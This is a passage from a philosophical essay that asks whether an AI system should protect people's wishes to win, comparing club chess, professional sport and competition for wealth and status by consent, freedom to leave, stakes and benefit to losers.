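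Danaher's more serious worry is about status. He suspects that wants easily turn into needs, and that people who no longer had to worry about food and shelter would soon pursue social standing with the same urgency. If that happened, many people in a world of games could end up playing because they were afraid of falling behind. Such a world would look much like the third policy from outside, but the players would no longer feel free to stop.

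### From the chessboard to wealth and status

If a system should protect Ruth's wish to beat Omar, perhaps it should also protect a rich man's wish to be richer than his neighbours. Both wishes are positional, and either might survive reflection. They differ mostly in the conditions under which the rivals compete.

| Condition | Club chess | Professional sport | Rank in wealth or status |
|---|---|---|---|
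| Consent | Both players agree to each match | Adults sign contracts, but many started as children | Most people never agreed to compete |
| Freedom to leave | Easy | Possible, at the cost of a career | Very hard, since other people go on comparing |
| Limited stakes | A bad mood for an evening | Income and sometimes health | Housing, jobs and influence |
| Benefit to losers | The game itself | Wages, and the play if they enjoy it | Sometimes large, sometimes none |

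The lack of consent is clearest in a passage from Marx that Drissen quotes. A small house is good enough while the houses around it are equally small, but if a palace goes up next door, the small house comes to seem like a hut. Its occupant has lost a contest he never entered, and he can leave it only by moving or by ceasing to care what anybody thinks. Omar can refuse a match, and if he plays and loses, his house doesn't seem any less adequate.

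Stakes matter because they can affect life outside the contest. If Omar loses at chess, he has only lost a game. Falling behind in wealth can leave him without a place to live or a say in how his town is run, and his children may inherit these disadvantages. Some of this can change. Drissen points out that nothing physical prevents several people from sharing a leader's tasks. The post is scarce partly because people value being the only one to hold it.

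Losers sometimes benefit from competition. Two laboratories that race for a prize may produce a vaccine sooner than either would alone, and the losing team can be vaccinated with everyone else. So not all competition for status outside games is wasteful. The race for larger houses is harder to defend on these grounds, because a larger house does not benefit the neighbours.

*Dunbar's Function* mentions a survey in which Harvard students said they would rather earn $50,000 among peers on $25,000 than $100,000 among peers on $200,000. If a student has nine peers, that choice reduces the group's total income from $1.9 million to $275,000. Ruth's wish to win imposes no comparable loss on Omar. If the student actually wants the others to be poorer, the preference is external in Dworkin's sense, and a system should not act on it. But the student may only expect to feel better, or to be able to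 afford the best house in the street, and those preferences are personal. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what people would do. One reader of the essay noted that people move to rich countries in large numbers. Another replied that he knew immigrants who had been despondent because their rank had fallen, even though their income had risen.

Nguyen gives another reason not to treat the rest of life as a game. He told IFLScience's *Why Is Modern Life So Exhausting?* that designers tune games' scoring systems for our pleasure, but that large-scale metrics are not tuned for it. A chess designer can change the rules if players are miserable. Nobody designed the ranking of people by wealth to be enjoyable, and nobody can adjust it when it isn't.

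A system could still help people who want to be ahead find contests that others are glad to enter. These could include contests at making money, provided that the points bought nothing outside the contest. Some would be satisfied with this. Others would say that the whole attraction of being rich is that it counts everywhere. Their wish may well survive reflection, but it requires the participation of people who haven't agreed to it, so a target that gives weight to everyone's considered wishes has reason to give this one very little weight.

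### Whether professional sport already fails

A sceptic can reply that the favourable column in the table describes a hobby, and that sport as most people know it fails the same tests. A gymnast may begin serious training at six, long before she can consent to it, and by twenty she may have no other qualifications. A footballer under contract can't simply join another club, and he risks losing his income, injuring his knees and, after enough blows to the head, brain damage. A skier who finishes fourth after ten years of training can't get those years back.

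The sceptic may conclude that the conditions are too strict. People admire professional sport, and if it is acceptable without full consent or limited stakes, then failing these tests can't be what makes competing for wealth wrong. Alternatively, the sceptic may conclude that professional sport is really a competition for money and status, and that it would be a mistake for a system to protect it on the grounds that Ruth enjoys playing on Thursdays.

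The second conclusion is nearer the truth, but it treats the conditions as all-or-nothing. A well-paid adult who chose a tennis career, and could live on her savings if she stopped, meets most of them fairly well. A boy whose family borrowed money for his academy fees meets hardly any. They may both want to win the same match, but his position is much worse because of what will happen to him if he loses and how little say he had in taking the risk, not because of the wish itself.

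Some defenders of elite sport would say that the risk is part of the value, and they have a fair point about pressure, but the pressure doesn't have to come from the threat of poverty or injury. Hurka's putt is harder when a championship depends on it, and a final in which nobody had much to lose might be dull to play and to watch. But club players get nervous over a trophy worth ten pounds, and Carlsen presumably still wants to win even though he already has more money than he needs.

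An AI system that followed the third policy would therefore have more to do in professional sport than in Ruth's club. It might help an academy keep its teenagers in school, or help a tour pay first-round losers enough to live on. It could do both without changing the players' wish to win or deciding who should win.
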